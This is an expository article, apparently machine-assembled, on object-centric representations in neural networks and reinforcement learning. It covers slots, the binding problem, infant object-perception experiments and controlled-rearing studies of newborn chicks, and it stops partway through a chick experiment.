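# Object-centric representations in deep learning and reinforcement learning

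## What it means to represent a scene as objects

An object-centric representation describes a scene as a set of vectors or records, one for each object. Most neural networks for vision instead turn an image into a single code, in which information about all the objects is spread over the same numbers. Researchers have built object-centric networks for images, video prediction, game-playing agents and robots. They hope these networks will learn from less data and cope better with unfamiliar scenes, and are encouraged by evidence that people perceive objects from early infancy. They disagree about whether a network must be designed to represent objects or will learn to do so with enough general training.

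Researchers sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines object-centric learning as an unsupervised method that splits a scene into objects without labels. The broader sense is more useful here because it doesn't specify how the network obtains its object representations.

### One scene, three descriptions

Suppose a short video shows a red ball rolling from left to right and passing behind a blue box. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 12,288 numbers. No fixed set of these numbers represents the ball. When the ball moves slightly to the right, values change along its left and right edges, and when it goes behind the box, the red values disappear even though the ball is still there.

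A network could compress the frame into a single feature vector of, say, 128 numbers. The vector may well preserve everything that matters, including the ball's colour and the box's position. But training alone determines what each number represents, and one number can vary with both the ball and the box.

The object-centric description has two records:

- position (3, 1), velocity (1, 0), appearance red and round
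- position (7, 1), velocity (0, 0), appearance blue and square

While the ball is out of sight, a network can keep its record and use the velocity to update the position. Psychologists use the term object permanence for treating a hidden object as still existing, and a separate record gives the network a place to store that object. Real networks learn vectors that are rarely this readable, and training usually doesn't specify which number should represent velocity. These vectors are commonly called slots. A network has several interchangeable slots, each meant to hold one object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Slot Attention, the network component that largely made the name familiar.

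Writing two records one after the other gives a single vector with exactly the same information. Separate records therefore differ from a single vector less in what they contain than in the assumptions that can be built into a network that uses them.

Each object has its own record, so painting a ball green changes only that ball's record. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this separation, and add that the features in a record have to act as a unit, so that they all disappear when the object does. The records also have to represent instances (this particular zebra) and not only classes (zebras in general), because a network with one slot for balls and another for boxes cannot represent two balls.

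The order of the records carries no meaning. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) explains why this matters with the task of finding a solar system's centre of mass, which is the same whichever planet is listed first. A standard fully connected network has separate weights for each position in its input, so what it learns about one ordering may not carry over to another. There are *n*! orderings of *n* planets, or 3,628,800 for ten planets, and in the worst case the network has to learn each one as a new problem. To avoid this, a network can apply one function to every planet and combine the results in a way that ignores order, for example by taking their mean.

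Predicting where each planet goes next takes a little more, because the planets pull on one another. Battaglia and colleagues write the next state of object *i* as

x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here g computes the effect of object *j* on object *i*, the sum adds up the effects from all the other objects, and f computes the new state of object *i*. The network uses the same f for every object and the same g for every pair, so it can use what it learns about a ball hitting a box for any other pair, and adding an object requires no new weights.

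This sharing works only if all records have a common format. If the third number means horizontal velocity in the ball's record and brightness in the box's, no single g can handle both. Greff and colleagues similarly argue that a relation such as "left of" or "bigger than" can be used to compare unfamiliar objects only if their descriptions share a format.

Identity over time is harder to secure because the slots are unordered, so the ball may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which describes a game-playing agent called ObjectZero, starts each frame's slots from the previous frame's result so that a slot tends to stay with its object. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same method for slot models trained on still images, and notes that some models trained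 on video learn the correspondence themselves. Visible features alone cannot determine identity. Greff and colleagues give the example of three identical cups being shuffled with a ball under one of them, and a more extreme example of a fairy-tale prince who becomes a frog.

### Inductive bias, and the ways an object bias gets in

All of these assumptions are inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything in a learner's structure, inputs or training that makes it prefer some solutions before it has seen the data. Infinitely many curves pass through three points on a graph, and a method that fits only straight lines has ruled out nearly all of them in advance. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a formal version based on the work of the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Let D be the training data, x a new input and A(x, D) the prediction of the learning algorithm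 A. The inductive bias is then the minimal set of assumptions B for which

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D)

In words, B is what one has to add to the data and the new input before the prediction follows by deduction.

Every learner relies on some bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that any learning algorithm that generalises better on some distributions generalises worse on others. They also show that the same bias can be introduced in different ways. For example, if a network's answer should not depend on where in the image a thing appears, its designer can use convolution, which applies the same filter at every location, together with pooling. The designer can also average the network's predictions over shifted copies of the image, or add shifted copies to the training set.

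A preference for objects can come in by several routes too:

- The network's structure. Slots with shared weights are the standard case, often with a decoder (the part that redraws the image) in which each slot paints only one region.
- The inputs. Locatello and colleagues observe that many models skip perception and take their object descriptions from the internal state of a simulator or game engine. Such a model never has to find the ball.
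- The training objective. When Locatello and colleagues train a network to list the properties of the objects in an image, they match predictions to labels by best fit, so that the network pays no penalty for listing the box before the ball. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds a weak supervisory signal to a slot model, to steer what the slots encode toward chosen concepts.

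A network without slots can still get an object bias from its training data if that data includes outlines of every object.

Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure, or bias, as "training data in disguise" because a good bias and a large amount of data can substitute for each other. They expect the advantage of a good bias to shrink on very large datasets and to be clearest when a learner has only a few examples of something new. A bias can also be wrong. For example, the 2026 planning models fix the number of slots in advance at the largest number of objects expected, in one case with an extra slot for the background. If a scene contains more objects than that, some of them have to share a slot.

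### The binding problem

Binding means working out which features belong to the same object and keeping them together. Greff and colleagues argue that ordinary neural networks are bad at this because the right grouping changes with every scene, while the architecture and weights that largely determine where information flows are fixed after training. They argue that this weakness accounts for much of neural networks' failure to generalise as people do, and they divide the binding problem into three smaller problems, which they call segregation, representation and composition.

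Segregation is the step that separates raw input into objects. What counts as an object depends on the task. Someone carrying a stack of chairs is best off treating it as one object, while someone counting the chairs must treat each separately, and someone repairing a chair needs to consider its parts. Greff and colleagues use predictability as a working criterion. They treat an object as a region whose parts predict one another well but predict their surroundings poorly. For example, one can guess the hidden half of a balloon from the visible half, but can't infer the balloon's presence from the forest behind it. Because useful objects vary so much, they think that neither hand-engineering nor labelled examples can supply an adequate notion of them, and that networks must learn it mostly without supervision.

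Representation is the problem of keeping objects separate once the network has found them. The usual example is a failure that the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network has four units, one each for red, blue, ball and box, and describes a scene by adding up the codes of the objects in it.

| | red | blue | ball | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
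| red ball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue box | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **both together** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **both together** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scenes get the same code. Each object's code is clear by itself, but adding them loses which colour went with which shape, and no later layer can recover it. A network could instead have a dedicated unit for every combination, such as "red ball". But ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes would take a thousand units, and the codes for a red ball and a red box would share nothing to show that both are red. Greff and colleagues raise this second problem about fully connected networks that learn features specific to each object. Two slots avoid both problems by keeping the first two rows of the table separate instead of adding them. Slots are the simplest solution, but some networks keep a single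 set of features and tag each one, for example by the timing of its activity, to mark which features go together.

Composition means using separate objects to make new inferences. If a scale shows that a ball is heavier than a box, and later that a star is heavier than the ball, one can predict that the scale will tip toward the star when it is weighed against the box, without having seen that pairing. To do this, a network must combine "heavier than" with whichever objects are present while keeping those objects intact, much as one puts values into the variables of an equation.

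### Object files

The psychology of attention had a version of the slot long before machine learning did. Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people register features such as colour and shape separately, and that attention joins them into objects. Consistent with this, people who see a display only briefly and have too much to attend to report illusory conjunctions, in which the colour of one thing goes with the shape of another. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, Treisman says that people with ordinary vision then have the same problem as patients with Balint's syndrome, a disorder that follows brain damage. We would expect the same errors from the four-unit code above. Similar errors occur when items are separated in time. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* reports that people asked to find a red digit in a rapid stream of grey ones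 often name a neighbouring digit instead. It also describes the question of how features become bound as unresolved after decades of research.

Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs introduced the object file in 1992 as the representation that holds an object's joined features. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, define it as a perceptual representation that keeps referring to an object over time while retaining information about its current and recent features. To preserve identity over time, a slot must likewise stay with the same object as its recorded features change. Locatello and colleagues say their slots resemble object files in that any slot can represent any object.

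The puzzle that led psychologists to binding, as Treisman saw it, is that experience seems unified even though the brain stores features in scattered places. *The Control of Event-File Management* sides with critics who call this a category mistake, because the scattering describes the brain's machinery and the unity describes a person's experience. The criticism does not apply to artificial networks, because the ambiguity of the code (1, 1, 1, 1) has nothing to do with experience.

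### Agents, policies and world models

Much of the interest in objects comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards, such as points in a game. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A model-free agent learns the policy directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what happens next, and can use it to plan or to practice in situations the model predicts. In the ball-and-box scene, the world model would predict where the ball comes out, and the policy would determine where the agent waits for it. Sample efficiency is how much data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

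*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates sample efficiency with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. The deep Q-network, a well-known model-free system from 2015, practised for the equivalent of about 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours. Successors soon reached 96% of the professional's score, but the published learning curve for one of them showed only 46% after 231 hours. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human had years of other experience, while the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and the question is what they bring to a new task and where they got it.

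### Where should the objects come from?

One way to get object representations is to build them into the network. Lake and colleagues count an early grasp of objects as part of the "start-up software" of human thought, citing evidence that infants expect objects to persist, hold together and not pass through one another. They think that adding object and physics primitives to deep networks could greatly speed up learning. In the Atari game Frostbite, for example, a network that already understood objects would cope more easily when a bear appears in the later levels. But they are "agnostic with regards to the origins of the key ingredients". An ingredient may be innate, built in or learned, as long as it is in use by the time the learner meets a new task. They doubt, without ruling it out, that a generic network trained on moving pixels would learn physical concepts that generalise as broadly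 as people's do.

Greff and colleagues want designers to give a network the right combination of inductive biases, such as separate slots, a common format and flexible routing, and let it learn the objects. They think symbol-like processing can emerge from these biases without explicit symbols, since the brain behaves like a symbol manipulator without them. They reject hybrid systems that attach a hand-written symbolic reasoner to a neural network, partly because these take too much engineering for each task and partly because the fixed interface stops the two parts from adapting to each other. Battaglia and colleagues similarly call the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning a false one. Goyal and Bengio add that larger datasets and more computing power are important but insufficient without further inductive biases.

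In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues for leaving objects out of the design. Sutton says that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped for a while and then held progress back, until general methods that could use more computing power overtook these approaches. Sutton credits search and learning with scaling in this way. The essay lists objects, along with space, multiple agents and symmetries, among the things that designers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about. Because the world is endlessly complex, Sutton argues, designers should build in only the methods that can discover and capture that complexity. Sutton does not call for a learner with no structure, and notes without objection that modern vision networks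 keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance. A capable agent may still end up representing objects. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," Sutton writes, and on this view objects are among the things for them to discover.

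## Looking-time experiments with infants

The claim that people perceive objects from early infancy is based largely on measurements of how long infants look at things. A 4-month-old can't answer questions and can barely reach for a toy, but will look longer at some sights than at others. Psychologists use these differences in looking time in two kinds of experiment.

### Habituation and violation of expectation

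In a habituation experiment, an infant sees the same display repeatedly. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time, typically two seconds, and the looks get shorter as the display becomes familiar. Once they have shortened by a set amount, commonly half, the experimenter shows new displays. Infants generally look longer at the new display that seems to them less like the old one, so the experimenter can compare looking times for two test displays to infer which one the infant sees as closer to the original.

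Violation-of-expectation experiments compare infants' responses to an impossible event and a matched possible one. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, explain that the method grew out of habituation in the 1980s. Habituation works because infants prefer novelty, so it needs repeated trials to make one display familiar. Violation of expectation instead works if infants use what they know to predict how an event will end and look longer when the prediction is wrong. Trials before the test may only introduce the parts of the event, and experimenters sometimes omit them. In a 1993 experiment, 4.5-month-olds watched a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it hung in mid-air.

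Infants might have looked longer at the unsupported box just because a box in mid-air is a striking sight. The experimenters therefore ran a control in which the hand put the box in the same two places but kept hold of it, and the difference in looking time disappeared. Another kind of control gives infants an explanation for the odd event. In a 1987 experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window without appearing in the window. Infants of 5.5 months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. But if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally long at both events. Two rabbits could produce the event without either crossing the window. A preference for the look of the scene would not explain the effect of seeing two rabbits first.

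### A rod behind a block

When the two ends of a rod stick out from behind a block, adults see one rod. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) asked whether 4-month-olds do too, because theories disagreed. Gestalt psychologists held that perception has an inborn tendency toward simple, regular forms, so infants should see one rod as soon as they notice that the ends line up and match in colour. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants at first see only the visible surfaces, and construct objects over two years by acting on things. A third possibility was that infants have an unlearned conception of objects as connected things that move independently of one another.

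In the first experiment, a black rod 53 cm long slid from side to side behind a block that always hid its middle. Trials continued until an infant's total looking time over three consecutive trials fell to half or less of the total for the first three. The experimenters then removed the block and alternated two displays, a whole rod and a rod with a 10 cm gap where the block had been. The broken rod should seem new to infants who had perceived one connected rod, and the whole rod should seem new to those who had perceived two separate pieces.

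Later experiments varied what moved and what the visible parts looked like. The table shows the recovery in looking, which is the time an infant looked at the first showing of a test display minus the looking time on the last habituation trial. Each row is the average for 16 infants.

| Display during habituation | Recovery to the whole object (seconds) | Recovery to the broken object (seconds) |
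|---|---|---|
| Rod moves, block still | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top of rod moves, bottom still (baseline) | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod still, block moves | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Black rod above, red polygon below, moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

Infants looked much longer at the broken object only when its visible ends had moved together behind a still block. The baseline group had no general preference for a broken rod. Colour and shape made no reliable difference. Infants saw a black rod and a speckled red polygon, out of line with each other, as connected as long as they moved together. They did not see a still equilateral triangle as connected, even though it is a simple, regular figure.

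Kellman and Spelke tested whether infants had looked equally after the still displays because they had attended only to the block. They showed another group the still rod, then the whole rod and two short pieces separated by a gap too large for the block to have hidden. These infants looked longer at the pieces, so they had noticed the visible parts of the rod. They apparently had no definite impression of the part behind the block.

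The main effect is large but short-lived. It comes mostly from the first pair of test trials, and the infants showed no reliable difference on the second pair. However, *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reports the same result in other infants with rods that moved up and down, or toward and away from the infant. In a further experiment, infants sat in a chair that swung from side to side. When the rod was still, its image shifted across the infants' field of view, and they responded as they had to still rods. When the rod moved in step with the chair, its image hardly shifted, and they saw a connected rod. The infants' perception therefore depended on the rod's motion in the world, which infants must work out before they can use it to find objects.

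Infants showed a similar pattern when they explored objects by touch. Four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth. If the rings moved rigidly together, the infants afterwards looked longer at a display of separate rings, and if the rings moved independently, they looked longer at connected ones. Spelke thinks the simplest explanation is a single process that serves both vision and touch, but concedes that two separate processes could happen to give matching results.

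Infants eventually use colour and alignment to judge whether visible parts belong to one object. When the parts of a stationary object matched in colour and lined up, 5-month-olds were undecided about whether it was one object, while 7-month-olds saw it as one. The 7-month-olds did not yet treat badly matched parts as two objects, as children aged two and a half did. Children thus seem to start using Gestalt cues one at a time, which Spelke takes as a sign that they learn the cues as they find out what objects tend to be like.

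The evidence is weaker for newborns. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, cites experiments in which newborns perceived a partly hidden moving rod as whole only when it moved stroboscopically, in rapid jumps. Spelke connects this with the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that processes such motion and may already work at birth. Newborns did not perceive the rod as whole when it moved smoothly, as 4-month-olds do. Their motion perception may have been too immature to supply the cue, or they may not yet have learned to use it.

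### From perceiving objects to predicting them

Spelke summarised the early experiments in four principles about how infants divide visible surfaces into objects:

- Cohesion: two points on visible surfaces belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- Boundedness: two points belong to different objects only if no such path links them.
- Rigidity: infants interpret objects as moving rigidly wherever they can, so surfaces that undergo different rigid motions belong to different objects unless a flexible link is visible.
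- No action at a distance: infants interpret separated objects as moving independently wherever they can, so surfaces that move rigidly together belong to one object unless a gap is visible.

The fourth principle explains why infants treat the moving rod as one object. The block hides any gap between the rod's ends, but the ends move together, which separate pieces would not be expected to do. When the rod is still, none of the principles determines what lies behind the block, which is consistent with the infants' indecision. The principles also can't separate a horse from its rider while the two move together. Spelke accepts that people need another process for this, such as recognising particular kinds of object.

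*Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) regrouped the principles into three that also govern what infants expect of objects they can't see. Each combines two constraints, so there are two ways to violate it. The ball and box are illustrations.

| Principle | What it requires | Events that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries | A ball comes apart as it rolls, or fuses with a box |
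| Continuity | A moving object follows exactly one connected, unobstructed path | A ball disappears and reappears farther along, or passes through a solid box |
| Contact | Objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch | A ball hits a box with no effect on either, or the box sets off before the ball arrives |

Evidence for contact includes a 1973 experiment in which infants repeatedly saw one object go behind a screen, after which a second object, half hidden at the far side, began to move. With the screen removed, the infants then saw the first object either hit the second or stop short of it. They looked longer at the event without a collision than did a control group that had not seen the partly hidden version.

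To test whether infants expect objects to move continuously, Spelke and colleagues used two screens with a gap between them. An object went behind the first screen and, after a pause, an object came out from behind the second, with nothing crossing the gap. Four-month-olds who had seen this later looked longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, as though they had inferred that there were two objects. The result was less clear when the object did cross the gap, since infants' preferences in a replication did not differ from baseline.

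Continuity includes solidity, the constraint that one object can't pass through another. Spelke and colleagues tested such expectations in 1992 and in related work soon after. In one design, an object moved behind a screen, which the experimenters then removed to show where the object had stopped. Infants looked longer if the object could not have reached that place by a connected, unobstructed path. They did not look longer if its resting place violated inertia, the tendency of objects to keep moving smoothly unless something stops them. Spelke also concluded from the 1992 experiments that young infants may not expect a falling object to keep falling until it reaches a surface that supports it.

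Infants who track an object's path may still not use its appearance to work out how many objects there are. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out alternately from opposite sides of one screen, never both at once. When the screen came down, the infants were no more surprised by one object than by two. Yet they had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed, because they looked longer during these events than when the two objects were identical shoes. A slot that tracks its object by following a continuous path, whatever the object's features, would behave in much the same way.

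Cohesion also matters for counting. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) describes a 2008 study in which seeing a single object, such as a cracker, split in two made crawling infants unable to keep track of quantity.

### Objects out of sight

Infants under 8 or 9 months usually don't search for a toy they have just watched someone hide. Piaget concluded that they lack object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. But they might instead be unable to organise the search, so Renée Baillargeon and colleagues devised a test in 1985 that required no reaching. Infants of 5.5 months watched a screen swing up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they habituated. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible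 event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had grown used to the screen's full swing. Baillargeon found the same effect at 4.5 months, and at 3.5 months in infants who habituated quickly. The effect disappeared when the box was outside the screen's path or absent. Margoni and colleagues interpret the result as showing that infants represented the hidden box, expected it to stop the screen and were surprised when it did not.

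Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson later repeated the experiment, habituating infants to either a 120-degree or a 180-degree swing. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) report in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded* that the original effect appeared again, but that infants also looked longer at 180-degree swings and at any event with a box in it. The impossible event has both features, so these two ordinary preferences might together produce the effect. Baillargeon's control with the box outside the path is some evidence against this, since it also combined a box with a full swing. Sirois and Jackson also measured the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort and in dim light, and found no extra widening for the impossible event. However, they had not shown that this measure could detect surprise at any age.

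Pätzold and Liszkowski designed a simpler test to fill that gap. An animated toy moved into an open door frame and either stopped there or continued out of view. The door closed for two seconds and opened again, sometimes on an empty frame. The empty frame looked the same in both cases but was surprising only if the toy had stopped inside. In 19 infants aged 18 months, pupils were wider when the frame was unexpectedly empty. A toy appearing in a frame that should have been empty had no such effect. Ten-month-olds showed no sign of expecting the hidden toy.

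The null result at 10 months is difficult to reconcile with object permanence at 3.5 months. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants don't represent hidden objects automatically, and may at first do so only when the object matters to an activity or social exchange they are engaged in. The measure may also have been too insensitive at 10 months, even though 18-month-olds succeeded. In two studies, recordings of brain activity in 6-month-olds showed a burst of fast electrical rhythms when an object was hidden, but the burst is brief, so it may reflect a memory trace that lasts less than a second.

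### Searching in the wrong place

Even after infants begin to search for hidden objects, they make the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy several times at one place, A, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at B while the infant watches, and the infant often reaches for A again. Piaget took this to mean that a 9-month-old's grasp of object permanence was still fragile.

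Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, review other explanations. Errors become more likely if the infant has to wait before reaching. Adele Diamond explained this by a memory of B that fades and fails to override the stronger habit of reaching to A. But infants make the error even when the toy lies uncovered at B, which is hard to explain by how they represent hidden objects. Another explanation is that the adult's eye contact and friendly talk may teach the infant that A is the place to look. In one study, 81% of infants erred with a communicative experimenter, 48% when the experimenter faced away, and 41% when the experimenter was out of sight. Dunn and Bremner point out that error rates near 50% may only mean that distracted infants were guessing.

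Their own experiment, with 48 nine-month-old infants, varied only the direction of the experimenter's gaze. When the experimenter looked toward B, the infants searched much more accurately. When the experimenter looked toward A, they repeated the error for longer. If a glance can change performance this much, the error is weak evidence that infants lack object permanence. But the infants' looks toward the experimenter after a search suggested that they had expected to find the toy where they reached. This counts against the popular idea that infants know the toy is at B but can't stop themselves from reaching for A.

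### How large the effect is

Most looking-time studies are small, and critics have long suspected that the field reads too much into noise. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They calculated two differences from each study:

violation-of-expectation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

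visual-novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last familiar trial

The visual novelty effect is a useful comparison because the expected event looks new but breaks no rule. Unexpected events added 2.1 seconds of looking on average, and visual novelty added 1.7. In standardised units, which account for variation in looking times, the effects were 0.290 and 0.239, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both effects are reliably above zero but modest, and a single study with 16 infants could easily miss either.

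The evidence for publication bias is mixed. Egger's test, which checks whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, found that they do for unexpected events. Selection models, which estimate whether studies without significant results are missing, found no bias. The trim-and-fill correction reduces the estimate from 0.290 to 0.166, and a selection model reduces it to 0.228.

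Kunin and colleagues also tested whether infants respond only to visual change. Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to unexpected events. Older infants reacted less to unexpected events, with no reliable change in their response to novelty. If one process produced both responses, the same factors should have affected both. These results are good evidence that infants form expectations of some kind, though they can't show which expectation drives the result of any one experiment.

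The analysis is less informative about objects than its size suggests, because most of the studies concern people and other agents, for example whether infants expect someone to take the shortest route to a goal. Judging by their names, only about nine of the 76 studies are about inanimate objects. The oldest paper dates from 2005, so the analysis excludes the original rod and drawbridge experiments. It found no difference between physical and psychological expectations, but with so few studies of objects it could have missed one.

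Infants' actions after a surprising event provide another check on what their long looks mean. *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) discusses experiments by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson in which 1-year-olds handled an object that had just behaved impossibly. The infants varied their actions in ways that tested the object's properties. They seem to have treated the surprise as a reason to learn about the object, which mere attraction to an unusual sight would not predict.

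### Knowledge or perception

Spelke calls what these experiments reveal core knowledge. She hypothesises that infants start with a few specialised systems, and the précis lists six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The systems work automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but they represent things that no one can see directly, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched. Spelke therefore places them between perception and belief. She once attributed infants' understanding of objects to the same faculty as explicit reasoning, but gave up that view when research found that adults use the same system to track objects unconsciously. She now favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the object system resembles the physics engine of a video game, which computes where each object will be a moment later.

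Scholl, whose research helped change Spelke's mind, goes further and suggests that core knowledge may simply be mid-level vision, the stage at which the visual system groups what it sees into surfaces and objects and follows them over time. Infants would then expect objects to persist because they see the world that way, without any theory about it. The strongest support for this view is that experiments on infants and adults keep producing similar results. For example, adults, like infants, lose track of an object that splits in two, and the adult finding led directly to the cracker study. Scholl also notes that adults' object files can survive an interruption of at least eight seconds, which suggests that perception is not too fleeting to explain infants' memory for hidden things.

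The match is imperfect. Infants distinguish characters who help from characters who hinder, but nobody has shown that vision picks out helping. Spelke's reply relies on such cases. Navigation requires remembering places that are out of view, and social life requires remembering how people are related, and it is hard to call either of these seeing. The match is much closer for objects, and Scholl quotes Spelke's remark that "there is truth to this view". If Scholl is right about objects, the nearest counterpart in a machine would be the part of a network that divides up the scene, rather than a separate module for reasoning about physics.

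### What looking times say about innateness

Spelke's 1994 case for innateness drew on which regularities infants know, as well as how young they were. Infants seemed to expect continuity, which has no exceptions among everyday objects but is hard to observe because things drop out of view with every eye movement. Young infants seemed not to expect gravity or inertia, even though the effects of both are visible all day. If infants learned these regularities from observation, they should have learned about gravity and inertia first. However, the 4.5-month-olds in the mid-air box experiment did seem to expect an unsupported object to fall, which makes the contrast less sharp.

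The other argument, from Spelke, is that infants could not have learned their principles for reasoning about objects by watching objects. To learn that objects fall when they lose their support, an infant must already recognise the thing that lost its support and the thing that fell as the same object. Infants appear to use the same principles to pick out objects as to reason about them, so they would need the principles before they could learn from watching objects. The argument assumes that no more general process could pick out objects. Greff and colleagues' criterion, that an object is a region whose parts predict one another, is a possible candidate. People who train neural networks can test whether a system can learn to pick out objects by starting from this criterion.

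Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in a growing brain. They would treat every source of stimulation, including stimulation before birth, as potentially important until an experiment rules it out. Spelke replies that no experiment could meet this standard, and that it assumes in advance that learning is the answer. As a possible mechanism, she points to the eyes of fetal mice, which produce waves of activity that resemble the visual flow of moving through a scene. She speculates that similar activity before birth might rehearse the motions of solid objects.

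Another commentator, Schulz, criticised Spelke's definition of innateness as inadequate, and Spelke corrected it. She now calls a system innate if it is "present and functional" when an infant first gets usable information about the things it applies to. The experiments with 4-month-olds can't establish whether a principle is innate by that standard or learned quickly by eye, since those infants have had four months of watching things move. They do show that infants can perceive a hidden connection before they can crawl around objects or handle them skilfully, which is a serious problem for Piaget's theory. They don't show, however, what form such a principle takes in the brain. Spelke claims only that infants' perception operates "in accord with" her principles, and many mechanisms could meet that description, with or without anything like a slot.

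Testing newborns would be better, but they see poorly, and the evidence from stroboscopic motion is narrow. Researchers cannot ethically keep a baby from seeing objects for its first months, but they can do this with chicks by controlling everything the birds see from the moment they hatch.

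## Chicks raised in controlled worlds, and people playing games with disguised objects

Results from 4-month-olds could reflect early learning or knowledge present at birth. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) raises a third possibility, that an unlearned ability may take months to mature. Controlled rearing, in which a researcher determines what an animal sees from birth until the test, can help distinguish these explanations.

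Few laboratory animals can be raised with tight control over what they see. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that young primates, rodents and pigeons all need a caregiver, and seeing the caregiver could shape their vision. Domestic chicks walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so a researcher can hatch one in darkness and raise it alone. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see and trying to stay near it. In nature this is usually the mother hen, but chicks will also imprint on a red ball. An experimenter can then hide the ball and see where the chick goes to look for it.

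Chicks can find hidden objects within days of hatching. In a 1998 experiment, 5-day-olds that had learned to search behind a screen for the object they had imprinted on could also find it when it disappeared behind one of two screens. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (Chiandetti and Vallortigara, 2011), chicks chose between two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could conceal the object. The chicks had never seen one thing hide another, yet they consistently chose the screen that could hide the object, even when the experimenters had kept them from ever touching or pecking it.

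According to the review *Thinking chickens*, 2-day-old chicks pass some tests with fully hidden objects and fail others. They have trouble using the direction a ball was rolling to work out where it stopped, and they often do better when the task involves a social partner, such as an imprinted object.

### Objects that teleport

An animal could hatch with an expectation but give it up when experience contradicts it. To test this, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where hidden objects did not stay where they were (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*).

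Each chick lived alone in a white plastic chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with a computer monitor at each end. The experimenters wore night-vision goggles so they could carry the hatchlings there in darkness. The chamber held no solid objects. Even the food was grain in a transparent trough, because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape. Cameras in the ceiling tracked the chick, and a video-game engine controlled the monitors.

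In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days watching a red, three-lobed object move around an otherwise empty virtual room, where nothing ever passed in front of it. From day 5, a chick could start a test trial by walking up to the object. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor, one on each side. On some trials, the object moved behind one of them. On others, a screen slid to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side, so the chick had to infer the object's new position from the screen's movement. The object stayed out of sight for two minutes while the computer recorded which screen the chick stayed near.

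During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did when the screen had carried it. The preference was weak in the second minute. Each chick completed 1,351 trials on average, so the results for individual chicks are much more reliable than results from an infant's few looks.

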